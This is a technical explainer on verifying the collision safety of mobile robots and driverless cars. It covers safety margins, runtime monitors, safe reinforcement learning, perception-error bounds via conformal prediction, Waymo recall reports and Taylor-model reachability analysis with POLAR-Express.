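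A camera with a 60-degree view has $\gamma = 1.05$. On a curve with a radius of 50 cm, the Turtlebot can see the next 52 cm of its path and needs to see only 15 cm, so it may go ahead. If the radius is 10 cm, it sees only 10.5 cm and must slow down or take a wider curve. On a straight line the radius is infinite and the condition always holds, because the model limits the camera's angle of view but not its range. A camera that can't recognise obstacles more than 2 metres away would need an extra condition, and space hidden behind other objects needs separate treatment.

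The guarantee also needs some cooperation from obstacles outside the sector. If two robots drive side by side and each sees only a narrow strip ahead, they can collide when their paths cross, even though neither has broken its rule. Mitsch and colleagues recommend this kind of safety for structured places such as roads with lanes, where a robot following ordinary passive safety may have to stop for an obstacle close behind it when driving away would be better.

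### Errors in the robot's own measurements

Each margin also contains assumptions about the robot. Mitsch and colleagues proved versions of passive safety for errors in position, speed and braking. The following changes apply to the 0.77 m margin:

- If the position estimate may be off by 5 cm, the margin grows by 5 cm, to 0.82 m.
- If the speed reading may be off by 0.02 m/s, the robot has to calculate with 0.24 m/s, which gives 0.80 m.
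- If a slippery floor may halve the effect of the brakes, $b$ becomes 0.5 m/s² and the margin rises to 1.28 m.

A bad estimate of the brakes therefore has far worse consequences than a small error in the other two. The paper leaves errors in the measured distance to an obstacle for future work, but says they should be easier to handle than errors in the robot's position.

Proving that a robot will reach its destination requires further assumptions. An obstacle could keep moving into the robot's way, and a safe robot would wait forever. To prove that their robot can cross an intersection, the same team had to assume that the other vehicle always moves at some minimum speed, so it can't stop in the middle.

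### When the assumed speed is wrong

Suppose the Turtlebot holds its speed of 0.22 m/s and uses the 0.49 m margin, which is based on the assumption that nobody moves faster than 1 m/s. When the robot checks the margin, a person is just over 0.49 m away, so the robot carries on. But the person is walking towards it at 1.5 m/s. When the robot makes its next decision, 0.2 seconds later, the gap is only about 15 cm. The robot brakes, but the two touch 0.29 seconds after the check, with the robot still moving at 0.13 m/s.

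The theorem covers only obstacles that move at 1 m/s or slower, so it doesn't cover this person, who moved at 1.5 m/s. To keep the guarantee, the margin would have needed to be 21 cm larger, which is the extra 0.5 m/s multiplied by the stopping time of 0.42 seconds.

With the cruder margin of 0.77 m, the same robot would have stopped in time, because that margin allows for an acceleration the Turtlebot can't reach. The extra distance would protect the robot from people walking at up to about 1.7 m/s. But this protection is accidental, and a robot with a higher top speed might not have it.

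Setting $V$ higher than an obstacle's real top speed does no harm to safety. Aniculaesei, Arnsberger and colleagues (2016), in *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments*, found the same asymmetry in a model of a service robot that meets an obstacle head-on. The robot stops in time if the assumed top speed is at least as high as the real one, and otherwise brakes too late. But if an engineer sets $V$ very high to be safe, the robot will hardly move near people.

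A compromise is to base $V$ on measurements. Mitsch and colleagues suggest that $V$ could be the top of a range containing most of the observed speeds, for instance two standard deviations above the average. The guarantee then holds only with some probability. If the speeds follow a bell curve, about 2.3 per cent of obstacles move faster than $V$, so a robot that meets a thousand people a day would meet about 23 whom the proof does not cover.

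### Testing the assumptions during operation

A *monitor* is a program that checks during operation whether events still fit the model used in the proof. In an example from Aniculaesei and colleagues, the assumed top speed of obstacles is 0.2 (in the units of their model). At design time the real limit is 0.15, so the proof applies. Later an obstacle moves at 0.25. The monitor reports that this violates the assumption, and the robot goes into a state from which it can brake without a collision.

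That monitor tests a single number. ModelPlex, a method by Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer, produces a monitor for everything in the model. The model itself is no use for this, because it contains differential equations and free choices ("any acceleration up to $A$") that a computer can't run through quickly. ModelPlex works as follows:

1. Before deployment, an engineer describes the controller's rule and the robot's motion in a formal model and proves that the model is safe.
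2. A theorem prover converts the model into a test that contains only arithmetic. The test compares the values at one moment with those at a later one. A proof comes with it, showing that any pair of values that passes is possible in the model.
3. During operation, the monitor receives the controller's proposed command and checks it against the rule before the robot carries it out. This part is the *controller monitor*.
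4. After the robot has moved, the monitor takes a new set of readings and checks whether the model's equations could have led from the old values to the new ones. This part is the *model monitor*.
5. If either check fails, the robot takes a prepared emergency action, such as braking.

The readings can arrive at irregular intervals, as long as no gap is longer than $\varepsilon$. Aniculaesei and colleagues also describe a third part, the prediction monitor, which calculates the worst outcome a command could have if the robot's motion differs from the model by a limited amount.

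For passive safety, the controller monitor first checks that the obstacle's measured speed is at most $V$. It then accepts a command to brake fully, to stay put if the robot has already stopped, or to follow a new curve if the acceleration is permitted and the obstacle is far enough away. Suppose a learned controller proposes speeding up from 0.22 m/s, and the required distance is 0.77 m. If a person is 0.90 m away, the monitor accepts the command. If the person is 0.70 m away, the monitor rejects it and the robot brakes.

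Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, give a model monitor for a car on a straight line. If the car starts at position $p$ with speed $v$ and chooses acceleration $A$, then after $t$ seconds its speed must be $v + At$ and its position must be $p + vt + At^2/2$. For example, a car that coasts at 0.2 m/s for 0.2 seconds must move exactly 4 cm. If its wheels slip and it moves only 3.5 cm, the monitor reports that the model is wrong.

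On a real robot, such an exact test would fail constantly because of sensor noise. Bohrer and colleagues therefore allow the robot to stray from its ideal path by a fixed tolerance, and they prove safety for the whole strip. In their simulated car tests, more aggressive controllers violated the model's assumptions more often.

A tolerance also makes a monitor less sensitive. If a robot measures a person's speed by comparing two positions taken 0.2 seconds apart, and each position may be off by 5 cm, the speed may be off by 0.5 m/s. Someone walking at 1.5 m/s can appear to be walking at 1 m/s. A monitor that reports only definite violations of the 1 m/s limit will miss this person, while one that also reports possible violations will stop the robot for people walking at 0.6 m/s.

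### Monitors for a controller that is still learning

A controller monitor needs no information about how the controller computes its commands, so it can check a neural network as easily as a handwritten program, even while the network is still in training. In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually chooses those that lead to higher rewards more often. Without restrictions, the actions it tries include ones that cause crashes.

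Fulton and Platzer call their remedy justified speculative control. Before each action, the algorithm uses the model monitor to check whether the last movement fits the model. If it does, the learner may choose only actions that the controller monitor accepts. If it doesn't, the learner may choose any action. Fulton and Platzer prove that the learner reaches only safe states, both during and after training, when the model is accurate and the learner can observe the complete state. A model is accurate if it allows whatever the world does after a permitted action.

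They tested this with a simulated car that has to follow another car without hitting it or losing it. They compared ordinary reinforcement learning with the restricted kind, first in a world that matched the model and then in one where the distance between the cars had a 5 per cent chance of jumping by two units. The table shows how the controllers performed from 12,848 starting situations after 100,000 training steps.

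| Training | Crashed | Fell behind | Kept a steady distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| With monitors, accurate model | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| Without monitors, accurate model | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| With monitors, random jumps | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |
| Without monitors, random jumps | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

The zero in the first row is what the theorem predicts. But the controller with monitors did its job in under 4 per cent of cases, and it nearly always avoided a crash by falling behind. The comparison also rather favors the method, because the learner it is compared with drives poorly, crashing from four out of five starting points. These results support the claim that the monitors prevent crashes, but they don't show that the method produces a useful controller.

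The controller may choose any action after a violation because, once the model is wrong, actions based on it may not be safe either. Arbitrary actions may also be unsafe, and this phase has no safety guarantee. In a variant of the method, the learner gets a reward for returning to situations that the model describes. When the jumps happened half the time, this reduced the number of crashing states from 41 to 34.

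### Choosing among several models

A robot that detects an unfamiliar object may be unable to predict whether the object will stay still, move in a straight line or move in circles. Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, give the robot a separate model for each possibility and a safety proof for each model.

Engineers create these models with *verification-preserving model updates*, which change a model and its proof together so that the new model also has a valid proof. For example, one update makes a stationary obstacle move in a circle, changes the controller's rule so that the robot keeps clear of the whole circle, and adds the steps that the proof now needs. Other updates add noise to the motion or fill in a measured value. Engineers apply these updates before deployment because they take too much computation to do while the robot is moving.

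During operation, the robot may take an action only if it is safe according to every remaining model. After each action, the algorithm removes the models whose monitors don't fit what happened. The robot provably stays safe if one of the original models is accurate, because an accurate model always fits what happens. The algorithm therefore never removes that model, and every action the robot takes is safe according to it. As the algorithm removes wrong models, the robot has more actions to choose from. A second version removes wrong models faster by favouring actions for which the models predict different results.

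The test used the car-following task with an unknown factor that changed how strongly the car accelerated. The new algorithm had no crashes and avoided 204 more crashes than justified speculative control over 1,000 training episodes. It requires that at least one action is always allowed under all the remaining models. If one model allows only braking and another allows only driving on, the robot has no permitted action.

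How much the robot can learn about a new obstacle depends on how the models describe it. Suppose the obstacle never moves in one model and moves in a circle in another. If the object stays still for a second, the algorithm can discard the circle model. But if the object is a person who then walks off, neither model was accurate, so the guarantee no longer holds. The alternative is to include a model in which the obstacle can move at any speed up to 1 m/s. That model also allows the obstacle to stand still, so watching a motionless object can never rule it out. The robot must then keep the 0.77 m margin for every box it meets.

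### What a monitor cannot detect in time, or at all

A monitor raises an alarm only after an assumption has been broken. In the earlier example of the person walking at 1.5 m/s, the robot needs two readings to measure their speed, so the alarm comes 0.2 seconds after the first sighting. By then only 15 cm are left, and the robot needs a gap of 35 cm to stop before contact. It was going to brake at that moment anyway, so the alarm makes no difference. If the first sighting had been at 70 cm or more, the robot could have stopped in time. Bohrer and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own system, which brakes when the motion no longer fits the model but can't give the usual guarantee that braking will be enough.

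A monitor can't warn about a change that hasn't happened yet. A person walking at 0.9 m/s who suddenly runs violates no assumption until the first fast step. Similarly, the only sure way to find out that the floor is too slippery is to brake on it, so the margin should allow for a slippery floor, even though this makes it much larger.

The hardest case is an obstacle that no sensor reports. In Ivanov and colleagues' hallway, some reflective surfaces appeared to the laser scanner as open space. A monitor that compares the measured distance with the margin would use the false distance and raise no alarm. If the readings are exactly those of an empty hallway, any program that depends only on them must produce the same output in both situations. An alarm triggered by the invisible obstacle would therefore also go off in the empty hallway, and the robot would never move.

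## How detected obstacles become unsafe regions

All the checks described so far use the positions of the obstacles. A robot has to work these out from its sensor readings, and a program then turns the result into an unsafe region $U$ that a verifier can compare with the reachable set. Suppose someone leaves a square cardboard box with 40 cm sides in front of the Turtlebot. The program goes through five steps:

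1. It detects that there is something new in the scene.
2. It works out where the object is on the map.
3. It chooses a simple shape that contains the object.
4. It enlarges the shape by the size of the robot.
5. It enlarges the shape again to allow for measurement errors.

A final unsafe region that is too large causes false alarms and unnecessary detours, while one that is too small can let a safety check pass just before the robot hits the obstacle.

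### From a laser reading to a point on the map

A laser ray gives a distance $\ell$ at a known angle $\varphi$ from the robot's heading. If the robot's estimated state is $(x, y, \theta)$, the ray hit something at the point

$$\big(x + \ell\cos(\theta+\varphi),\ \ y + \ell\sin(\theta+\varphi)\big).$$

For example, take a robot at $x = 1$, $y = 2$ with a heading of 90 degrees. A ray pointing 30 degrees to its right measures 1.5 metres, so it hit something at $x = 1.75$, $y = 3.30$. If the nearest object on the map in that direction is a wall 4 metres away, the ray has probably hit a new object.

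A heading error matters more for distant objects. If the estimated heading is off by 2 degrees, the calculated point is off by 5 cm at 1.5 metres and by 10 cm at 3 metres.

### Points, boxes and polygons

All the laser points lie on the sides of the box that face the robot. If the robot faces one side squarely, the points form a line 40 cm long, and the scan doesn't show how deep the box is. The program can keep the separate points or fit a shape around them.

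Musau and colleagues represent the walls of their racetrack as a long list of closely spaced points. This works as long as the gaps between points are narrower than the car. If the gaps were wider, the car's computed path could pass between two points, and therefore through the wall, without touching either.

Musau and colleagues represent the other static obstacles as boxes whose sides are parallel to the axes of the map. Checking whether two such boxes overlap takes only four comparisons, but the boxes fit badly around anything that stands at an angle. If the cardboard box is turned by 45 degrees, the box around it has sides of 57 cm and twice the cardboard box's area. A diagonal wall 4 metres long would need a box of 8 square metres, which could fill most of a room.

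Polygons can fit an obstacle more closely than a single box. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Black-Box Reachability Analysis* (Selim, Alanwar and colleagues, 2022) represents obstacles as collections of convex shapes with flat sides, so an L-shaped desk becomes two rectangles. Checking for overlap then requires solving a small optimisation problem instead of making four comparisons. The method assumes that the robot senses every obstacle instantly and accurately, and the paper leaves perception errors to future work.

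### Enlarging the region by the robot's size

The Turtlebot's state contains the position of its centre, but its body extends 10 cm in every direction. A round robot of radius $r$ touches an obstacle $O$ when its centre is within $r$ of some point of $O$. If $B_r$ is a disc of radius $r$ around zero, the positions at which the robot touches the obstacle are

$$O \oplus B_r = \{\,o + e \;:\; o \in O,\ e \in B_r\,\}.$$

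This region is the *Minkowski sum* of the box and the disc, which contains every sum of a point from one and a point from the other. It is all the floor that the disc covers as its centre moves over every point of the box.

For the cardboard box and the Turtlebot, the result is a square with rounded corners, 60 cm across. Its area is 0.35 m², made up of the box (0.16 m²), four 40 by 10 cm strips along the sides (0.16 m² in total), and four quarter-circles at the corners (0.03 m² in total). A program can also safely use the full 60 cm square (0.36 m²), because the sharp corners only make the region slightly larger than necessary.

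A robot that isn't round needs a different unsafe region for each heading. A simpler option is to draw a circle around the whole robot. For a car 50 cm long and 30 cm wide, that circle has a radius of 29 cm, although the car extends only 15 cm to each side. The car may therefore fail the safety check at a gap it could easily drive through.

To account for the robot's size, the program can enlarge either the obstacle or the robot's reachable set, and the overlap test gives the same result. Musau and colleagues enlarge the reachable set by adding the size of the car to every box in it. If the program enlarges neither, the test treats the robot as a point, and enlarging both counts the robot's size twice.

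### Allowing for measurement errors

The measured shape $\hat{O}$ never exactly matches the true shape $O$. If errors in the laser readings can shift any part of the outline by up to 3 cm, adding a disc of radius 3 cm to $\hat{O}$ gives a region that contains the whole real box.

The error in the robot's own position has a less obvious effect. Suppose that the position estimate may be off by 5 cm in any direction, and the heading is exact. The error in the distance between the robot and an obstacle depends on how the obstacle got onto the map:

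- For a wall that was on the map from the start, the distance may be off by 5 cm.
- For a box in the current scan, there is no extra error. The program places the box relative to the robot's estimated position, so both shift by the same amount.
- For a box that the program remembers from an earlier scan, the distance may be off by 10 cm. The estimate may have been 5 cm too far left then and 5 cm too far right now.

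If $\varepsilon_d$ is the largest detection error and $\varepsilon_l$ the largest error due to localisation, the complete region is

$$U = \hat{O} \oplus B_r \oplus B_{\varepsilon_d} \oplus B_{\varepsilon_l} = \hat{O} \oplus B_{r + \varepsilon_d + \varepsilon_l}.$$

The table follows the cardboard box through these steps, assuming that the robot remembers it from an earlier scan.

| Region | Width | Area |
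|---|---|---|
| The box as measured | 40 cm | 0.16 m² |
| Plus the robot's radius, 10 cm | 60 cm | 0.35 m² |
| Plus detection error, 3 cm | 66 cm | 0.42 m² |
| Plus localisation error, 10 cm | 86 cm | 0.69 m² |

The final region is more than four times as large as the box, even without any allowance for braking distance. Staying outside this region is sure to prevent a collision with the box only if the errors stay within their limits of 3 and 10 cm.

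Musau and colleagues measured the effect of localisation error in simulation. Their car uses a particle filter, which keeps many guesses about its position and heading. In some runs the check used the car's exact position, and in others it had to cover every guess. Covering every guess made the reachable set 3.5 times as large, but reduced the share of time that the learned controller drove only from 80 per cent to 77 per cent. Localisation error had a much larger effect when the parameters of the car's motion model were also uncertain by 45 per cent. Covering every guess then cut the learned controller's share from 38 per cent to less than 2 per cent.

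### Where a moving obstacle could be

A region around a person's present position is out of date as soon as the person takes a step. Musau and colleagues therefore define the unsafe region as the static obstacles $O$ together with the reachable set $R_i$ of each of the $N$ moving obstacles:

$$U = O \,\cup\, \bigcup_{i=1}^{N} R_{i,[0,T]}.$$

To compute $R_i$, the program needs a model of how the obstacle moves. Musau and colleagues assume that the other cars keep their current speed and direction for the whole horizon, usually one second. Mitsch and colleagues use a more cautious model for passive safety, in which an obstacle may move in any direction at any speed up to a limit.

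The unsafe area differs greatly between the models. The table shows how much floor a person could cover within one second under each model, if the person fills a circle with a radius of 25 cm and is walking at 1 m/s. The middle row is a compromise in which the person's velocity stays constant, but the measured velocity may be off by 0.2 m/s both along and across the direction of travel.

| Motion model | Area after one second |
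|---|---|
| Constant velocity, measured exactly | 0.70 m² |
| Constant velocity, measured with an error of up to 0.2 m/s | 1.23 m² |
| Any motion up to 1 m/s | 4.91 m² |

With a two-second horizon, the first area grows to 1.20 m² and the last to 15.9 m². The last area grows faster because the circle of places the person could reach widens in every direction, while the person's path only gets longer, in proportion to the time.

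The small region is correct only if the person keeps walking straight ahead. Someone who turns sharply leaves it within a fraction of a second, and a check based on it can approve a command that leads to a collision. Straight-line prediction is also wrong for racing cars on a bend. In Musau and colleagues' simulations, the other cars drove at 0.5 m/s. At that speed, a car on a bend with a 1-metre radius ends up 12 cm from its predicted position after one second. The large region covers every turn and every sudden stop, but it would completely block a corridor 2 metres wide.

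The definition of $U$ also discards timing, because $U$ includes everywhere the obstacle goes during the horizon. Suppose two cars drive in the same direction at 1 m/s, 60 cm apart. In one second, the front of the rear car covers the next metre of track. The lead car starts 60 cm ahead, so the regions the two cars cover overlap and the check fails, although the gap never changes. A program can avoid this false alarm by comparing where both cars could be at each moment, instead of over the whole second.

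### What the Turtlebot and racing car experiments include

The two main experiments with runtime checks differ considerably in how much of this they do.

| Step | Yang and colleagues (Turtlebot) | Musau and colleagues (racing car) |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of the obstacle | Its detected location | Boxes, and points for the walls |
| Size of the robot | No enlargement described | Added to the car's reachable set |
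| Error in the obstacle's position | No enlargement described | Only in a separate test |
| Error in the robot's position | No enlargement described | Only in a separate test |
| Moving obstacles | None | Constant velocity |

Yang and colleagues use an obstacle's detected location as the unsafe region. As they describe it, the check compares this region with the path of the robot's centre. That path could pass 1 cm from the obstacle without overlapping it, even though the robot's body would hit it. The computed reachable set is usually a little wider than the true one, which gives some accidental protection, but a proof can't rely on it. To prove that the robot's body stays clear, they would have to expand the unsafe region by at least the robot's 10 cm radius.

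Musau and colleagues account for the size of the car, but they assume it has access to the positions and velocities of its opponents. A real car would have to estimate these with its own sensors. In a separate test, they replaced the exact values with ranges. The opponents' reachable sets grew significantly, but this mattered only when the cars were close together. It therefore reduced the use of the learned controller less than uncertainty about the car itself did.

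### Setting the enlargement from calibration data

A laser's technical data often includes a firm limit on its distance error. A neural network that recognises objects has no such limit, since it may put a box half a metre from a chair or miss the chair altogether. In *Perceive With Confidence*, Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024) choose how much to enlarge detected obstacles by measuring the network's errors in many example rooms. They use *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that turns past errors into a limit that the next error will probably not exceed.

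Suppose someone has measured one error in each of 400 rooms, and a new room comes from the same source. If all 401 errors are ranked by size, the new one is equally likely to be in any position. It therefore has at least a 341/401, or 85 per cent, chance of being no larger than the 341st smallest of the old errors. This is true for any distribution of errors.

Dixit and colleagues applied the method to 3DETR, an existing network that takes three-dimensional measurements from a depth camera and outputs a box around each object it finds:

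1. They created 400 simulated rooms, each 8 metres square, with one to five chairs in random places.
2. In each room they ran the network from a fixed set of 2,000 sampled robot states. For each one, they worked out how far the boxes would have to grow on every side to contain all the visible chairs.
3. The largest of these distances became the room's score.
4. They ranked the 400 scores and chose one of the higher ones as the enlargement for every future room.

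The chosen score has to rank a little higher than 341st, because a set of 400 rooms might be unusually easy. Dixit and colleagues wanted to be 99 per cent sure that their set would give them the promised 85 per cent, which requires roughly the 357th score. This enlarged each obstacle by about 75 cm on every side, so a box 50 cm wide became 2 metres wide.

The robot can shrink these enlarged boxes by looking again. Suppose a chair extends from 2.0 to 2.5 metres along a line. The network places it between 1.9 and 2.3 metres from one position, and between 2.2 and 2.7 metres from another. Adding 0.75 metres to each side gives boxes from 1.15 to 3.05 metres and from 1.45 to 3.45 metres. If both enlarged boxes contain the chair, so does their overlap, so the program keeps only the part from 1.45 to 3.05 metres. The region shrinks in this way as the robot moves. This works only for stationary objects,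 and a single bad view can remove part of a real chair from the region, so the enlargement has to be large enough for every view.

Each room's score comes from its worst position rather than the usual average over positions, because the average depends on where the robot tends to go, and the robot takes new routes once the boxes change. Averaging gave an enlargement of only 5 cm. In 100 new simulated rooms, the version based on averages treated part of a chair as free space in 54 per cent of runs and the robot hit something in 14 per cent, while neither happened with the version based on the worst position.

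The team then tested both versions on a four-legged robot in 30 arrangements of real chairs. The robot was safe in 90 per cent of trials with an enlargement of 73 cm. With the version based on averages, it misjudged free space in every trial and hit a chair in half of them.

Retraining the network on similar rooms reduced the enlargement, but only up to a point, because rooms used for retraining could not also be used for calibration. The enlargement was 64 cm with 200 rooms for each purpose, and rose to 93 cm with 300 for retraining and 100 for calibration.

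### What the 85 per cent refers to

In at least 85 per cent of new rooms, the enlarged boxes contain all the visible chairs from every sampled position. In the other rooms, at least one view may leave part of a chair outside its box. The percentage applies to whole rooms, not individual detections, and it can't be used to identify the rooms where the boxes fail. If a robot works for years in a single office and that office is one of them, its boxes may leave out part of the same chair every day.

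The new room must also come from the same source as the calibration rooms. Calibration with simulated chairs gives no guarantee for a warehouse full of shelves or a room with a glass table. The real chairs in the hardware test were new to the network, but they were still chairs in a room of the same size. The robot succeeded in 27 of 30 trials there. This is consistent with the guaranteed 85 per cent but does not confirm it, because the same result would be plausible for any true rate between about 73 and 98 per cent.

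Failure in up to 15 per cent of rooms would be far too frequent for many uses, but a stricter guarantee takes more data. To be 99 per cent sure of covering 99 per cent of rooms, an engineer needs at least 459 calibration rooms. Covering 99.9 per cent with the same confidence takes at least about 4,600. With only the minimum number of rooms, the enlargement has to equal the worst score among them, so a single room with a very bad detection could make the boxes so large that the robot has nowhere to go.

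### Obstacles that the sensors miss

If 3DETR detects one chair and misses another, the box around the first has to grow until it also covers the second. If it detects nothing, there is no box to enlarge. Dixit and colleagues' scores include missed chairs that are in view, but similar failures elsewhere can have many causes.

Thin objects can fit between two laser rays. If a scanner sends out one ray per degree, neighbouring rays are about 5 cm apart at a distance of 3 metres, so a chair leg 2 cm thick may not appear in the scan until the robot is closer. A scanner that measures only one horizontal plane also misses a tabletop above that plane and a low step below it. The robot may therefore detect only the legs of a table, put four small unsafe regions on the map and treat the space between them as free.

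Glass can let a laser ray through, so the sensor measures the distance to the wall behind it. The reflective surfaces in Ivanov and colleagues' hallway had a similar effect. Enlarging every unsafe region by 10 cm doesn't help, because the program never creates a region for the glass.

Other objects appear too late. Dixit and colleagues' robot could move at up to 0.8 m/s and made a new plan once a second, so it could travel 80 cm between plans. Its camera covered distances from 1 to 5 metres, so it would not measure a chair that someone put down 70 cm in front of it.

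An object may also be partly hidden. If the robot can see only the back of a chair above a table, the network has to estimate where the rest of the chair is. The calibration covers such estimates if the example rooms contain similar cases. It does not cover chairs that are completely hidden, so the robot has to avoid those by treating unseen space with caution.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers the software of 1,212 company-owned driverless vehicles, some of which had hit chains, gates and similar thin barriers on public roads. The US road safety regulator had listed seven such collisions between December 2022 and April 2024, and Waymo reported nine more, the last in December 2024. Nobody was injured. Every vehicle had received a software update by the end of that month, and Waymo says the update made such collisions much less likely.

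The company attributes the collisions to either how the software detected the object or how it responded. If the software never detected the chain, the unsafe region was missing, so a reachability check would have passed. If it detected the chain but responded wrongly, a check with the correct region could have raised an alarm. The recall report does not list how many collisions had each cause.

### Hazards without a solid shape

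Some places are off limits even though a robot could physically drive through them. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) concerns 3,871 vehicles that might enter construction zones on freeways. On six occasions in April 2026, cars in Phoenix drove past signs marking a ramp as closed. In May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo attributes this to the software failing to recognise the zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. A program that puts only a small unsafe region around each cone leaves the lane between them free, so it also has to identify the lane as closed.

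Indoors, a map based on shape alone shows an expensive rug as free space because the rug is almost as flat as the floor. Coffee spills and areas behind caution tape cause the same problem. In *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback*, Santos, Li and colleagues (2025) let a person describe such hazards in words, for example "Avoid the area surrounded by caution tape". A vision-language model, a neural network trained on images and text, finds the object in the camera image and draws a box around it. The program uses the camera's depth measurements to project that box onto the floor, then adds the projected area to the unsafe region.

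In a simulated home gym and a simulated hallway, the robot drove over the forbidden mat and rug when it used only the map. It avoided both when the spoken hazards were added to its unsafe region and a safety controller enforced that region. A real robot also drove through a taped-off area without this method, then stayed out of it once the method was used. These three scenes show that the approach can work, but they are too few to show how often it fails.

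The size of the region depended heavily on the person's wording. When the person referred to the "floormat and weights", the unsafe region had 0.83 times the correct area, so it left out at least 17 per cent of the places the robot should have avoided. When the person referred to the "exercise station" instead, the region was four times too large and covered most of the room. Santos and colleagues suggest calibrating the model's output, for example with Dixit and colleagues' method. The calibration rooms would then have to be paired with the different ways people describe the same hazard.

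An instruction can also come too late for the robot to avoid a region. In the gym, the program took 3 seconds to update its safety calculation after a new region appeared. The robot avoided the mat when the instruction came 6 or 9 seconds into the drive. When the instruction came at 12 seconds, the robot could not avoid the mat completely, and the safety controller could only steer it off as fast as possible.

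## Checking the controller against a new unsafe region while the robot moves

Once a program has turned a detected box into an unsafe region, the robot has to check whether its learned controller is about to drive it into that region. Yang and colleagues do this for the Turtlebot with POLAR-Express, which calculates both the network's future commands and the resulting motion. Musau and colleagues use a method that takes less computation for the racing car, leaving out the network and calculating where the car would go if it kept carrying out its current command.

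### One control period, worked by hand

Suppose the Turtlebot is driving in a straight line towards a goal 40 cm away. Its network is a single neuron that sets the speed to

$$v = \max\big(0,\ 0.5\,(0.4 - x)\big),$$

where $x$ is the robot's position in metres, so the robot slows down as it gets closer. It starts somewhere between 0 and 2 cm and makes a decision every 0.2 seconds. With plain intervals, the first period looks like this:

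1. The network commands 0.20 m/s at $x = 0$ and 0.19 m/s at $x = 0.02$, so the speed is between 0.19 and 0.20 m/s.
2. In 0.2 seconds, the robot moves between 3.8 and 4.0 cm.
3. The rearmost start plus the shortest move gives 3.8 cm, and the foremost start plus the longest move gives 6.0 cm.

The interval has grown from 2.0 to 2.2 cm, but the true range of positions has shrunk to 1.8 cm. A robot that starts at 0 moves 4.0 cm and ends at 4.0 cm, while one that starts at 2 cm moves 3.8 cm and ends at 5.8 cm. The interval calculation went wrong in its third step, where it combined the foremost starting position with a speed that the network commands only at the rearmost one.

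The error builds up. After ten periods, the robot is really between 26.1 and 26.8 cm, but the interval extends from 23.8 to 29.0 cm. If an unsafe region begins at 28 cm, the interval check raises a false alarm.

A formula that gives the robot's later position in terms of its starting position $x_0$ avoids this. After one period the robot is at $0.9x_0 + 0.04$. After ten it is at about $0.349x_0 + 0.261$, which gives the correct range for any starting interval up to the goal. POLAR-Express does the same for networks and motions too complicated for an exact formula.

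### Polynomials with error intervals

Wang and colleagues represent each quantity by a *Taylor model*, which is a polynomial $p$ together with an interval $I$ that covers the polynomial's error. For every starting state $x_0$ in the permitted set, the true value $f(x_0)$ must satisfy

$$f(x_0) \in p(x_0) + I.$$

POLAR-Express starts with the robot's state and works through the network layer by layer. Multiplying by weights and adding offsets is easy because the result is another polynomial. The ReLU function is difficult because it has a kink at zero. *POLAR*, by Huang, Fan and colleagues, describes the predecessor of POLAR-Express and explains that standard Taylor models can't handle functions with such kinks. It also notes that the error intervals quickly become very large as they pass through a network.

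The remedy is a *Bernstein polynomial*, which needs only the function's values at evenly spaced points, not its slope. If a neuron's input $z$ is between $a$ and $b$, the Bernstein polynomial of order $k$ for the ReLU function $\sigma$ is

$$p(z) = \sum_{i=0}^{k} \sigma\!\left(a + \tfrac{i}{k}(b-a)\right)\binom{k}{i}s^i(1-s)^{k-i}, \qquad s = \frac{z-a}{b-a}.$$

For an input between −1 and 1 and a polynomial of order 2, the three points are −1, 0 and 1, where the ReLU function equals 0, 0 and 1. Only the last term is nonzero, so $p(z) = (z+1)^2/4$.

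The ReLU function is convex, so this polynomial never falls below it. The gap between them is widest at the kink, where the polynomial is 1/4 and the function is 0. POLAR-Express lowers the polynomial by half the gap and uses the other half as the error in each direction:

$$\sigma(z) \in \frac{(z+1)^2}{4} - \frac18 + \left[-\frac18,\ \frac18\right].$$

If this neuron affects the speed with a weight of 0.02 m/s, its error can change the speed by up to 0.0025 m/s in either direction, or half a millimetre of travel per period. Raising the order from 2 to 4 helps only moderately, reducing the gap from 0.25 to 0.19. Narrowing the input range helps much more. If the input is between −0.1 and 0.1, the error is a tenth as large, and if the range doesn't include zero, there is no kink and therefore no error.

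### From commands to motion

The last layer of the network produces Taylor models for the speed $v$ and the turning rate $\omega$. POLAR-Express passes them to Flow\*, an existing program for differential equations, which extends the polynomials to include time. For the Turtlebot, the position along the $x$ axis at time $\tau$ within a control period is

$$x(\tau) = x_0 + v\tau\cos\theta_0 - \tfrac12\, v\,\omega\,\tau^2\sin\theta_0 + e, \qquad |e| \le \tfrac16\, v\,\omega^2\tau^3.$$

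At 0.22 m/s and a gentle turn of 0.4 radians per second, the error $e$ after 0.2 seconds is at most 0.05 mm. At the robot's maximum turning rate, it is up to 2.4 mm. The formula holds at every moment of the period, so the robot can't pass through an unsafe region undetected between two decisions. The cosine and sine also need polynomial approximations, which add small errors.

POLAR-Express repeats this for every control period up to the horizon, then tests the result against the unsafe region.

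The error intervals can still grow even when the errors themselves don't. For example, suppose the possible errors form a square 1 mm wide, and each step rotates it by 45 degrees. A program that draws a new upright box around the rotated shape after every step gets a box 1.4 mm wide, then 2 mm, and after eight steps 16 mm, although eight rotations make a full turn and leave the original square unchanged. POLAR-Express therefore stores each error interval along with the matrices that transform it, combines the matrices first, and calculates the size of the error only at the end. Wang and colleagues call this a *symbolic remainder*.

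This accuracy takes computing time, particularly when the polynomials have a high degree. With three state variables, a polynomial has up to 10 terms at degree 2, 20 at degree 3 and 35 at degree 4. With twelve variables, it has up to 91, 455 and 1,820 terms at the same degrees.

Only two of the seven verification programs that Wang and colleagues compare, POLAR-Express and Verisig 2.0, keep the connection to the starting state in this way. The other five calculate ranges for the network and the motion separately. These programs are easier to build from existing parts and often do well on simple problems, but their errors can accumulate badly when the starting set is large or the motion is strongly nonlinear.

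### Holding the current command fixed

The method that needs less computation runs the network once and computes where the robot could go if the resulting command stayed the same over the whole horizon. The amount of computation doesn't depend on the size of the network. The method also needs no model of what the sensors will measure later, so it works for controllers that receive laser readings or camera images.

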